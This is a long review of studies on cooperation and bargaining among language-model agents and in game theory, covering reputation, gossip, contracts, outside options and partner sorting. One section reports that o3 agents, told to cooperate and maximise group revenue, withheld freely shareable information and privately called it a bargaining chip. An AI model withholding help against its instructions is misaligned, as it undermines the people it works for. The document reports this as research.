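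The higher rates of Qwen3 and Phi4 in the last column came mainly from matches between teammates. Tonini and Galke attribute this to pressure from the rival team, in line with a theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups promote human cooperation better together than either does alone. The prompt and scoring suggest a simpler explanation, that agents favoured teammates partly because they were following instructions. In this version, the prompt set a high team score as a goal alongside a high personal one. Two teammates who both cooperate add 6 points to the team's total, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's score.

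Opening moves are more interesting because agents did not yet know who their opponent was. Even then, Qwen3 cooperated 39% of the time when agents had teams and played all opponents, compared with 27% without teams. For Phi4, the figures were 43% and 29%. But two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so it had some reason to start by cooperating. Cogito did not follow this pattern. It also scored worst on questions about the rules and state of the game, so its high cooperation may not have been strategic.

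### Four mechanisms with the same models

These experiments use different models, games and prompts, which makes them hard to compare. Tewolde and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the six models and four games fixed and changing only the rules around them. They tested four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same agents keep playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
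- With reputation, agents get a random new partner every round and see what it did in up to three earlier rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and their partners in turn.
- With mediation, agents can hand their decision to a third party, whose published plan depends on who else has done so.
- With contracts, agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

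The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones. This average could not be calculated for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After better earners spread |
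|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not available |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not available |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues had expected smaller differences, because the mechanisms have similar guarantees in theory. They prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, selfish players can sustain that outcome under repetition, mediation, contracts or the fuller version of reputation. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. The proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the agreed behaviour.

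The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't establish which one the agents will reach. That depends on how hard the cooperative equilibrium is to find, which differs a lot between mechanisms. A good contract changes the payoffs so that an agent no longer has to predict what others will do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. One good proposal could also be enough for the whole group, because the agents voted and then nearly always accepted the winning contract.

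Reputation is much more demanding for an agent, which has to read a partner's record, guess from it how the partner will act, and trust that future partners will read its own record the same way. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the models' explanations under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents found contracts and mediators easier to understand, while extra history became clutter. This would explain why the fuller records did worse than the simple ones.

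Cooperating also did not reliably bring cooperation in return, so the models had little reason to build a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Agents lack a record only at the start, so part of this gap may be due to cooperation declining over the game.

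Unlike the agents in RepuNet, those in *CoopEval* could not choose their partners. An agent with a bad record could get worse terms, but it would still be included just as often. Letting agents choose partners might make reputation more effective, but no one has yet tested this with the same models and games.

### Reputation across generations and through gossip

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) describes an early test of reputation among language models, in which 12 agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. The program assigned the pairs. Each donor decided how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that turn's recipient had given before, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, joined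 by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This went on for ten generations.

Over the generations, donations rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and showed no clear trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each model's best run, the more generous agents were increasingly likely to survive in six generations with Claude but only two with GPT-4o. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model.

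Two criticisms limit what the experiment can show about reputation. First, new agents may write more generous strategies whichever agents survive, a caveat that Vallinder and Hughes raised and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) repeats. Checking this would require a comparison in which survival does not depend on wealth. Second, the game had a fixed end. Nobody can repay a donor after the last round, so a selfish agent should keep everything in that round. Donors in the round before then have nothing to gain either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Claude agents' generosity therefore went against their incentives.

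In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a game where reputation could make giving worthwhile for selfish agents. The game has no known end, and no two agents meet twice. A donor can give up c so that the recipient gains b. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Donors and recipients swap roles each round, so an agent that gives up c now can receive b in the next round. If others help only agents with a clean record, and an agent values next-round reward at a fraction γ of reward now, giving is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. The main experiments set γ at 0.99.

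Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything, while GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, every model gave more, at rates from 60% to 100%. Gossip also made earnings more equal among GPT-4o mini agents. Their Gini coefficient fell from 0.63, when some agents gave without getting anything back, to 0.02, when nearly all of them gave. The six models that never gave without gossip had a coefficient of 0 in that condition because all their agents earned nothing.

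Some models followed their incentives more closely than others. In games with a known last round, the four reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. The reasoning models also reduced their giving more than the chat models did when the game put less weight on future reward. So the rigidity of the small models in Gao and Raffo's experiment is not a general trait of language-model agents.

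Gossip probably helped because each message included a judgement as well as a fact. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, giving dropped sharply. Similarly, the agents in *CoopEval* saw records of past actions but had no agreed way to judge them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models from several families and generations also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation.

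Such a system depends on how fairly the agents judge. In one of the RepuNet settings, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it did little to warn agents about bad partners. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current language models tend to judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation reliably. Judgements can also depend on more than conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), nearly all models rated donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background that their names suggested, so an agent could lose partners because of its name. The context of the interaction made an even bigger difference to the ratings.

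Later work on successive generations helps explain why the early results differed so much. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, let users copy the agent set-ups that earned most. Large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three of its games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. In *CoopEval*, the cooperative GPT-4o also died out when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, but the same selection pressure produced almost full cooperation under repetition, mediation or contracts. Copying successful agents spreads whatever behaviour the rules reward, so it doesn't reliably produce cooperation by itself.

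### Capable agents that do not help

In all of these games except matches between teammates, an agent gives up some of its own payoff by cooperating. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this sacrifice in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces of information held by others. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy, and a public directory showed who held what. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. A simple program that always requested pieces, answered requests and submitted on time completed 204 tasks.

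The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% of that number, while OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, compared with 50% for the smaller o3-mini. Across the eight models, a general measure of capability had almost no correlation with results (r = 0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. When a program made all the requests, agents mainly had to answer them, so low scores suggested that they weren't helping. When the program instead answered every request, agents only had to ask and submit, so low scores suggested a lack of skill. The table shows each result as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

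| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (tests helping) | Answers automated (tests skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The three most skilled models helped least, and the agents' private reasoning may explain why. About 39% of o3's recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as a bargaining chip, although the game had no trading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produced no such recorded thoughts. A bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output but slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's. Step-by-step instructions for the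 best procedure helped all eight models and doubled GPT-5-mini's output.

Ability is therefore a poor guide to how useful a partner will be. A record of completed work could even be misleading, because the tasks an agent completes depend on what others send it, not on what it sends them. When its teammates helped automatically, o3 completed 95% of the maximum number of tasks. In a mixed team, it could look like an excellent partner while its teammates waited for information from it. Yadav and colleagues did not test mixed teams, so this is an inference from their results.

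A record of how often an agent answers requests would be more informative. In the normal game, GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more pieces than others had asked for. But this record may not predict how helpful an agent will be in a team that works differently. The o3-mini agents answered 95% of requests in the normal game, yet their group completed far fewer tasks once the program made the requests for them. If automation had only removed a source of error, their output should have risen. Agents that answer a few requests from teammates may not answer a large number of automatic ones.

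## How unequal alternatives lead to unequal splits

In most of the games so far, the rules fixed what each agent earned from an encounter. When partners have to divide a joint reward themselves, the split depends on what each would get without a deal. The two main theoretical rules for dividing the reward can give very different splits, even when the reward and the partners' alternatives are the same.

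### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose two agents can earn a prize P together. If they fail to agree, agent 1 gets d1 and agent 2 gets d2. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two equally skilled negotiators would settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains over these disagreement payoffs. If agent 1 gets x and agent 2 gets the rest, the product is

(x − d1)(P − x − d2).

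The two gains always add up to the surplus, P − d1 − d2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So x − d1 = P − x − d2, which gives

x = (P + d1 − d2)/2.

Each agent gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. With P = 10, d1 = 4 and d2 = 0, the surplus is 6, so agent 1 gets 4 + 3 = 7 and agent 2 gets 3. The product of the gains is 3 × 3 = 9, whereas an even split would give gains of 1 and 5 and a product of only 5. (This simple formula assumes that an extra unit of reward is worth the same to an agent however much it already has. Nash's general version allows for attitudes to risk.)

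Only the difference between d1 and d2 matters, so agent 1 gains as much from lowering d2 by one unit as from raising d1 by one. The ability to harm the other side is therefore a source of bargaining power. A threat that would lower d1 by one unit and d2 by three would move the split by one unit in agent 1's favour. Nash analysed such threats in 1953, but Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the result holds only if agents can bind themselves in advance to carry out their threats.

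### When a better alternative changes nothing

Now suppose that agent 1 must leave the negotiation to get its 4. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued that economists had often been naive in treating such outside options as disagreement payoffs. In their analysis, as in the house sale, an outside option matters only if it is better than the deal the agent would otherwise get. Two equally patient agents would split the 10 evenly, so an option of 4 changes nothing, while an option of 6 makes the split 6 to 4.

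| Agent 1's alternative (agent 2 has none) | Split if it is a disagreement payoff | Split if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |
| 4 | 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 |
| 6 | 8 to 2 | 6 to 4 |
| 8 | 9 to 1 | 8 to 2 |

In a game where two agents take turns proposing how to split a reward, a reward that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ as much. The responder accepts an offer if it is at least as good as refusing and making its own offer in the next round. If the proposer's share is x, the responder could get x by proposing next round, which is worth δx now, so its share must be δx. The shares add up to 1, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 53% and the responder 47%. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50. A responder that can leave will do so only if its outside option is worth more than the δ/(1 + δ) it can get by staying.

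Patience also affects the split in the same game. If offers follow each other very quickly and agent 2 discounts future reward at twice agent 1's rate, agent 1 gets two thirds of the prize even if neither agent has an alternative.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton also ran a laboratory experiment, in which the outside-option principle predicted the results well compared with the conventional approach.

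### Which rule applies

The split depends on what could happen while the agents negotiate. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons for reaching a deal: impatience and the risk that negotiations break down. If a client might cancel the job at any moment, leaving agent 1 with 4 and agent 2 with nothing, the 4 is a disagreement payoff and the split is 7 to 3. The same formula applies when agents negotiate over a stream of income and one of them keeps earning during the talks, like a worker with other income during a strike. If agent 1 can get its 4 only by choosing to leave, and nothing else will end the talks, the outside-option principle applies and the split is 5 to 5.

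Many cases fall in between. Suppose negotiations break down at an average rate λ, and both agents discount the future at rate ρ. If an agent would receive b after a breakdown, this counts as a disagreement payoff of λb/(λ + ρ). When the two rates are equal, agent 1's breakdown payoff of 4 counts as a disagreement payoff of 2, and the split is 6 to 4.

The split also depends on when an agent can leave. In the game above, an agent can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so its partner always has a chance to persuade it to stay. If an agent can instead leave after its partner refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. The game then has multiple equilibria, and the partner believes the offer is final in only some of them. Whoever writes the negotiation protocol for software agents makes such choices, and may influence the split without intending to.

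The two rules sometimes agree. In the case of A, B and C, A's alternative was worth 9 and B's was worth 3. These add up to the whole fee of 12 that A and B could earn together, so no surplus is left to divide and both rules give 9 to A and 3 to B.

### People exploit a strong position less than theory predicts

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) tested the disagreement-payoff formula with 176 people, who bargained in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and every completed string added £0.15 to their disagreement payoff. Some pairs then had two minutes to exchange proposals. Others played the Nash demand game, in which both people named a demand at the same time. If the demands totalled £10 or less, each person got what they demanded. Otherwise, each got their disagreement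 payoff.

According to the formula, the gap between the two shares should equal the gap between the disagreement payoffs. The table shows how much the agreed splits changed with those payoffs, as a percentage of the predicted change.

| | Neither disagreement payoff above £5 | One disagreement payoff above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand game | 25% | 72% |
| Open negotiation | 68% | 87% |

With disagreement payoffs of 4 and 0, these figures imply a split of about 6.4 to 3.6 in open negotiation and 5.5 to 4.5 in the demand game, instead of the predicted 7 to 3. Only the 87% figure is statistically consistent with people fully exploiting their position. In most of the earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review, people responded between about 40% and 88% as strongly as predicted.

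Players' attraction to even splits seems to explain much of the shortfall. When neither player could get more than £5 without a deal, 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in open negotiation were exactly even. When one player could get more than £5 without a deal, an even split would have lost that player money, and these shares fell to 5% and 8%. The attraction was probably stronger in the demand game because players could not negotiate and had to guess what the other would ask for. Even so, 38% of pairs in the demand game failed to agree, compared with 20% in open negotiation.

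Bargainers may favor an even split because it is fair or because it is the obvious split to agree on, and Anbarci and Feltovich do not determine which. The difference matters for software agents because those with no preference for fairness might still settle on 50–50 if they need a way to coordinate.

### Where good alternatives come from

When agents can choose partners, an agent's alternative to a deal is usually a deal with another partner, so the value of that alternative depends on how many partners are available. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider a seller with one item and two buyers who each value it at 1. At any price below 1, the buyer who missed out could offer the seller slightly more and both would gain, so the only stable price is 1. The seller gets the whole surplus because there are fewer sellers than buyers.

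But the buyers have to be able to compete. Suppose the seller can talk to only one buyer at a time, by telephone, and the other cannot interrupt. Hanging up and calling the second buyer would put the seller in the same position as before, so the threat is not credible. If the two buyers are identical, the price can then stay near one half, as if there were only one.

If neither side is scarce, free choice of partners tends to give equally productive agents equal shares. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated 500 individuals that met in pairs to produce and share a resource. Some produced twice as much as others. At each meeting, the program picked one individual at random to propose a division, and the other could accept it or look for another partner. Individuals that gathered more of the resource had more offspring, which inherited their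 offers and minimum demands with occasional mutations. The first generation offered nothing and accepted anything.

When new partners were quick to find, equally productive pairs evolved to split evenly, while a less productive individual gave a more productive partner 66%. Both splits reflect what each individual could get with another partner. If the productivities are 2 and 1, two highly productive individuals make 4 together and get 2 each, so neither has any reason to take less than 2 of the 3 it would make with a less productive partner. That leaves 1 for the less productive partner, the same as it would get with another less productive individual.

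When finding a new partner took a long time, offers stayed low for thousands of generations. Whoever set the split took most of the resource, even when the other individual had produced most of it. Productivity improves an agent's bargaining position only if the agent can easily switch partners.

Partner switching can also protect an agent whose consent isn't needed for a deal. Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa (2016), in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game*, simulated 1,000 agents in a network. One agent proposed a division to two others, and the proposal passed if either accepted. When agents rarely changed partners, proposers favoured the responder most similar to themselves and offered the other little. When agents often dropped their partners from the game that earned them the least, favouritism disappeared and offers to each responder rose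 to about a third of the total.

As switching became more common, proposers first treated the responders more equally without giving up any of their own share. They raised their offers only when switching was even more frequent. At low rates, switching made responders less demanding, because a responder that rejected an offer risked losing both the payoff and its partners. Earlier simulations of the two-person ultimatum game also found that partner switching makes fair offers more likely to evolve.

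### Unequal demands that become conventions

Unequal splits can also arise between agents with the same alternatives. In the Nash demand game, any split that uses up the whole prize and leaves both agents at least as well off as they would be without a deal is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent always demands 70 out of 100, the other does best by asking for 30. The equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect from each other.

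In a 2001 model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, such expectations can become conventions. *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) summarises and re-examines the model. Randomly paired agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 out of 100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Each agent remembers the demands of its most recent opponents (the last ten, for example) and usually makes the demand that would have earned it the most against them. About one time in ten, it makes a random demand instead.

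Asking for 30 always yields 30. Asking for 50 fails whenever the opponent demands 70, so it earns less than 30 on average once more than 40% of the opponents an agent remembers have demanded 70. An agent that has met many such opponents therefore tends to ask for less. Opponents that nearly always see demands of 30 do best by asking for 70, which reinforces the pattern.

Axtell, Epstein and Young then gave the agents arbitrary tags, such as red and blue, and let them keep separate memories for each colour. In some runs, agents of one colour came to demand 70 from agents of the other, who asked for 30, although the agents differed only in their tags. These demands add up to the full 100, so the total reward is as high as under an even split. No agent could do better by changing its demand while the others kept theirs. Random demands can eventually overturn such a convention, but the expected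 wait grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory.

Weisbuch changed how the agents learn. They kept a running record of what each demand had earned them, gave older results less weight, and were more likely to repeat profitable demands. In an untagged population that responded moderately to differences in past profit, everyone came to demand 50. With a stronger response, the outcome depended on the starting point. All agents might ask for 50, all might ask for 30 and leave 40% of every prize unclaimed, or some might ask for 30 and others for 70. Weisbuch concludes that such models explain how existing discrimination grows and persists, but not how classes emerge from nothing. An even start therefore matters more for agents that learn this way.

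Unequal disagreement payoffs can make one convention more likely to emerge than another. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) used evolutionary models of academic collaboration in which one partner had a higher baseline of success, less to lose from a failed project, or more to gain from working alone. In each case, the less powerful partner could end up with the worse deal.

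Suppose two agents split 100 by each demanding 30, 50 or 70, and a failed deal leaves the stronger agent with 20 and the weaker one with nothing. The weaker agent does better by asking for 30 than for 50 once more than 40% of its opponents demand 70. The stronger agent does better by asking for 30 only once more than two thirds of its opponents demand 70, because it still gets 20 when its demand of 50 fails. If half the agents on each side begin by asking for 70, the weaker side will tend to lower its demand to 30 and the stronger side will not. The Nash formula would give the stronger agent 60, but a convention can give it 70.

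### Why a small group may learn to accept less

Group size can have a similar effect even when both groups have the same alternatives. If 100 agents meet at random and ten of them belong to a minority, each minority agent has 90 majority agents among its 99 possible partners, while each majority agent has only 10 minority agents among its 99. Minority agents therefore gain experience with the other group nine times as fast as majority agents do.

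This quicker learning can hurt the minority. *The cultural Red King effect* (O'Connor, 2017) shows in agent-based models that the minority tends to get less directly because its members meet the majority more often than majority members meet the minority. (The name comes from a similar idea in biology, that the slower-evolving of two species can get the better deal.) Suppose agents can demand 40, 50 or 60, and at first everyone chooses at random. Asking for 40 always yields 40, while asking for 50 yields 33 on average and asking for 60 yields 20. Minority agents learn to ask for 40 first. By the time majority agents have learned much about the minority, most minority agents they meet ask for 40, so asking for 60 yields the most.

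The effect depends on the payoffs and on the agents' initial demands. If the possible demands are 30, 50 and 70 and agents again start at random, asking for 50 earns 33 on average, while asking for 30 earns only 30. Both groups then learn to ask for half, and the difference in learning speed does no harm. If majority agents started with low demands, the faster learners would be the first to claim the larger share. A small group is at a disadvantage only when a low demand is the best response to the opponents it first meets.

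O'Connor finds that the effect also occurs when agents interact through networks. Risk aversion, a preference for one's own group, and norms that already discriminate all make it stronger. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, note that Mohseni and colleagues found the effect among experimental subjects in 2019, so it is not confined to simulations. They also cite work in which minorities fall behind through other mechanisms, so a minority's low share alone does not show that this mechanism caused it.

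Software agents show this effect only if they keep learning from their encounters and treat the groups differently. Minority agents must also keep dealing with majority agents, though they might instead respond to bad splits by avoiding them. A language-model agent with no memory between encounters could not learn a convention this way, though it might have picked one up from its training text.

### Identical learners, equal and unequal bargains

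The tagged agents could make only three demands and could not negotiate. Kamp and Fish (2024) found in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* that unequal splits can also be stable in a hiring market with full bargaining. All firms and candidates are equally skilled, a coin toss decides who makes the first offer, and either side can leave and look for another match. The agents differ only in their strategies, including what they threaten to do if a negotiation does not go as expected.

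Kamp and Fish prove that two types of candidate can receive very different wages in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no agent would gain by deviating at any point and so every threat is credible. For example, if the two types are equally common, δ is 0.9 and the model's parameter for returning to the market is 0.4, their conditions allow one type to get 70% of the surplus and the other 10%, but also allow everyone to get half. The unequal outcome lasts because all agents share beliefs about what each type could get elsewhere, and the resulting wages make those beliefs true.

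An outside option can therefore depend partly on convention. If every firm expects a candidate to accept 10%, that candidate has poor alternatives. Access to more firms would not help unless some of them had different expectations.

The proof shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that agents in the full market would learn it. Kamp and Fish study learning only in a simpler game with two players and a finite number of rounds. In that game, a standard online learning algorithm can converge on an unequal split between identical agents, depending on its starting point and how it breaks ties.

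Reinforcement learners can also reach equal splits without a built-in preference for fairness. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game repeatedly, taking turns as proposer. Each offer and each minimum demand could be low, half or high. With the low offer at 30%, the agents mostly settled on half if they learned slowly and gave future reward a lot of weight. They usually settled on the low offer if they forgot past experience quickly or gave future reward little weight.

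Fair offers emerged when a responder that had been accepting low offers began to insist on half. Some deals then failed, until either the proposer raised its offer or the responder gave in. Both outcomes were stable once reached. The size of the low offer affected which was more likely. With slow, far-sighted learners, nearly all offers were fair when the low offer was 10%, and about 80% were fair when it was 25%. At 45%, fair and low offers were about equally common. This makes sense because a responder has less to lose and more to gain by holding out for half when the low offer is smaller.

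The agents could not change partners, and neither had a better alternative. The results also held when the roles were random or fixed, so the agents did not need to take turns. The results depended on the responder holding out long enough for the proposer to learn from the refusals.

### When language-model agents stop acting equally

Language-model agents may treat equality as a default and abandon it when it requires them to give up too much. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents running on Gemini Pro in two games where each agent's choice affects the others' costs. In one, agents bid for shares of a resource. In the other, a Cournot game, they choose how much to produce, and a larger total reduces everyone's profit per unit.

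Some agents valued each unit more than others did. When the gap in valuations was small, the agents still chose similar actions, and at least one passed up the choice that would have given it the highest reward in that round. Above a certain gap, which Yao and colleagues do not specify, the agents abruptly switched to choosing whatever was best for themselves. In their fitted model, an agent gives up on equality when matching its opponent requires a larger sacrifice than it will tolerate.

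This resembles the human results, in which even splits largely disappeared once they would have cost one side money. But the agents weren't dividing a fixed prize, and equal actions didn't give them equal payoffs. In a Cournot game where the agents value a unit at 15 and 12 and each chooses a quantity of 3.5, they earn 28 and 17.5. To produce cooperation, Yao and colleagues also explained in the prompts how both sides could gain by holding back, and their example tells the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it. Agents told to maximise only their immediate payoff acted selfishly.

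### Strict responders and generous proposers

If agents learn what to offer from what others accept, a few agents with fixed standards might change the split for everyone. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, simulated this in an ultimatum game with 100 proposers and 100 responders. These agents represented humans and copied more successful members of their own group. Proposers offered 50% or 10% of the total, and responders insisted on 50% or accepted 10%. The researchers then added AI agents that always made fair offers or always insisted on them.

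AI responders promoted fairness much more effectively than AI proposers. When differences in payoff had little influence on whom the simulated humans copied, a single AI responder was enough to make fairness the norm in both groups. When the humans nearly always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 AI responders. AI proposers at best made only the human proposers fair, and in this second case they had no effect.

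Strict responders give proposers a reason to offer more, since a proposer that offers 10% earns less when low offers are rejected. Generous proposers instead affect responders' incentives. They offer half to everyone, including responders that would have taken 10%, so responders gain nothing by being strict, and human proposers can go on making low offers to them.

Song and colleagues also tested an AI proposer that offers half only to responders that insist on it and 10% to the rest. This policy rewards responders for insisting on half, and when copying was strict, it established fair offers with fewer AI agents than either unconditional type, despite being less generous. However, the model assumes that the AI knows in advance what each responder will accept. An AI that could predict this might equally use it to pay each person as little as possible.

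## What happens when agents pick partners by wealth, ability or group

An agent with good alternatives can demand a larger share or turn partners down. When many agents want the same few partners, those few can choose each other, and everyone else has to work with whoever remains. This is what economists call sorting, and it can increase inequality even when every pair splits its earnings evenly.

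### Why productive agents pair up

Suppose two agents have a productivity of 2 and two have a productivity of 1. Each pair earns the product of its members' productivities and splits it evenly.

| Pairing | Pairs earn | Total | Each productive agent | Each less productive agent | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 4 and 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four agents want a productive partner, but a pair forms only if both members agree. The two productive agents pair up because each earns 2 that way and only 1 with a less productive partner. This leaves the two less productive agents to pair with each other. Sorting raises total earnings from 4 to 5, but each less productive agent earns 0.5 instead of the 1 it would earn in a mixed pair.

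A less productive agent can't avoid this by accepting a smaller share. A mixed pair earns 2 in total, which is what a productive agent already gets in a sorted pair, so the less productive agent would have to give the productive agent all of it.

The result depends on how productivities combine. Suppose two agents have productivity 2, two have productivity 1, and each pair earns the sum of its members' productivities. Sorted pairs earn 4 and 2, and mixed pairs earn 3 each, so the total is 6 either way. If a mixed pair splits its 3 into 2 and 1, neither member could do better elsewhere. Debove and colleagues' simulated individuals evolved a split of this kind. But if a rule requires even splits, a productive agent gets only 1.5 from a mixed pair and will refuse to join one, because it would get 2 with an equally productive partner. Sorting then increases inequality without increasing the total.

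### Sorting among people

*Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) tested an arrangement much like this last one with 336 people. They played in pairs within groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, a person received either 75 or 25 units and decided how many to put into a pot shared with their partner. The program multiplied each contributed unit by 1.7 or 1.3, depending on the contributor's productivity, and split the pot evenly. A contributor got back only 0.85 or 0.65 of each unit, so keeping everything was always the selfish choice.

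Each group had two people of each type. The last column shows what a person of that type was worth to a partner.

| Type | Units per round | Multiplier | Partner's gain from a full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, productive | 75 | 1.7 | 63.75 |
| Rich, less productive | 75 | 1.3 | 48.75 |
| Poor, productive | 25 | 1.7 | 21.25 |
| Poor, less productive | 25 | 1.3 | 16.25 |

A rich, productive partner who contributed just over a quarter of their units was worth as much as a poor, less productive one who contributed everything.

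In 21 of the groups, the program assigned partners so that everyone met each type six times. In the other 21, people ranked the four types at the start of every round. The program paired people who had ranked each other's type first, then used lower-ranked choices to pair the rest. People knew their partner's type but not their identity or record.

Rich, productive people received 65% of all first choices. They played with each other in 73% of rounds, compared with 25% when the program assigned partners. Poor, less productive people played with each other in 67% of rounds, although they ranked their own type first only 17% of the time. Pairs of rich, productive people lasted 9.7 rounds on average, while pairs of one rich, productive person and one poor, less productive person lasted 1.4.

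At first, most people of every type wanted a rich, productive partner. Over time, people of the other types increasingly ranked their own type first, perhaps to avoid rejection. This preference developed after the groups had begun to sort, so an observer who saw only the later rounds might wrongly conclude that people simply like partners similar to themselves.

Contributions stayed fairly stable when people chose their partners but declined when partners were assigned. But people contributed 71% of their units when their partner was rich and productive and only 51% when their partner was poor and less productive. This gap arose mainly because people gave less when they didn't get the type of partner they wanted. Poor, less productive people were therefore doubly disadvantaged, because their partners had little to give and gave a smaller share of it.

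| | Starting endowments | Assigned partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rich, productive type | 38% | 34% | 52% |
| Share of the poor, less productive type | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The last two columns refer to earnings from the shared pots. The four types' shares alone would give coefficients of about 0.13 and 0.33, so the published figures probably include differences between people of the same type. Either way, partner choice raised the coefficient by about 0.2.

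Stallen and colleagues found no reliable difference in total earnings between the two conditions. This is partly because a contributed unit creates an extra 0.7 or 0.3 units whoever the partner is, and the pairing only determines who gets half of the result. Sorting could therefore raise the total only by getting people to contribute more. But sorting could increase inequality even when everyone played every round and received half of each pot they shared.

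The stakes were low, as people earned about €1 on average from their decisions. The sorting was also weaker in groups recruited through a commercial website than in those from Leiden University.

### Past conduct and endowment

The earlier models of partner selection supported cooperation because a rejected defector could become more attractive by cooperating. Choosing partners by endowment instead rewards agents for something they may be unable to change. A person who starts with 25 units, for example, cannot choose to have 75.

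People consider both wealth and fairness when choosing partners. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) had people choose between partners who differed in both. When two candidates were equally fair, people usually took the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially if wealth was likely to change. A record of fairness can thus make up for poverty, but only if others can see it, and participants in Stallen and colleagues' study could not see one another's records.

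A record of what people gave can also favour the rich if it shows amounts. Someone who gives 30 of their 75 units looks more generous than someone who gives all of their 25. Showing the share given instead would avoid this, although a selfish partner would still care about the amount.

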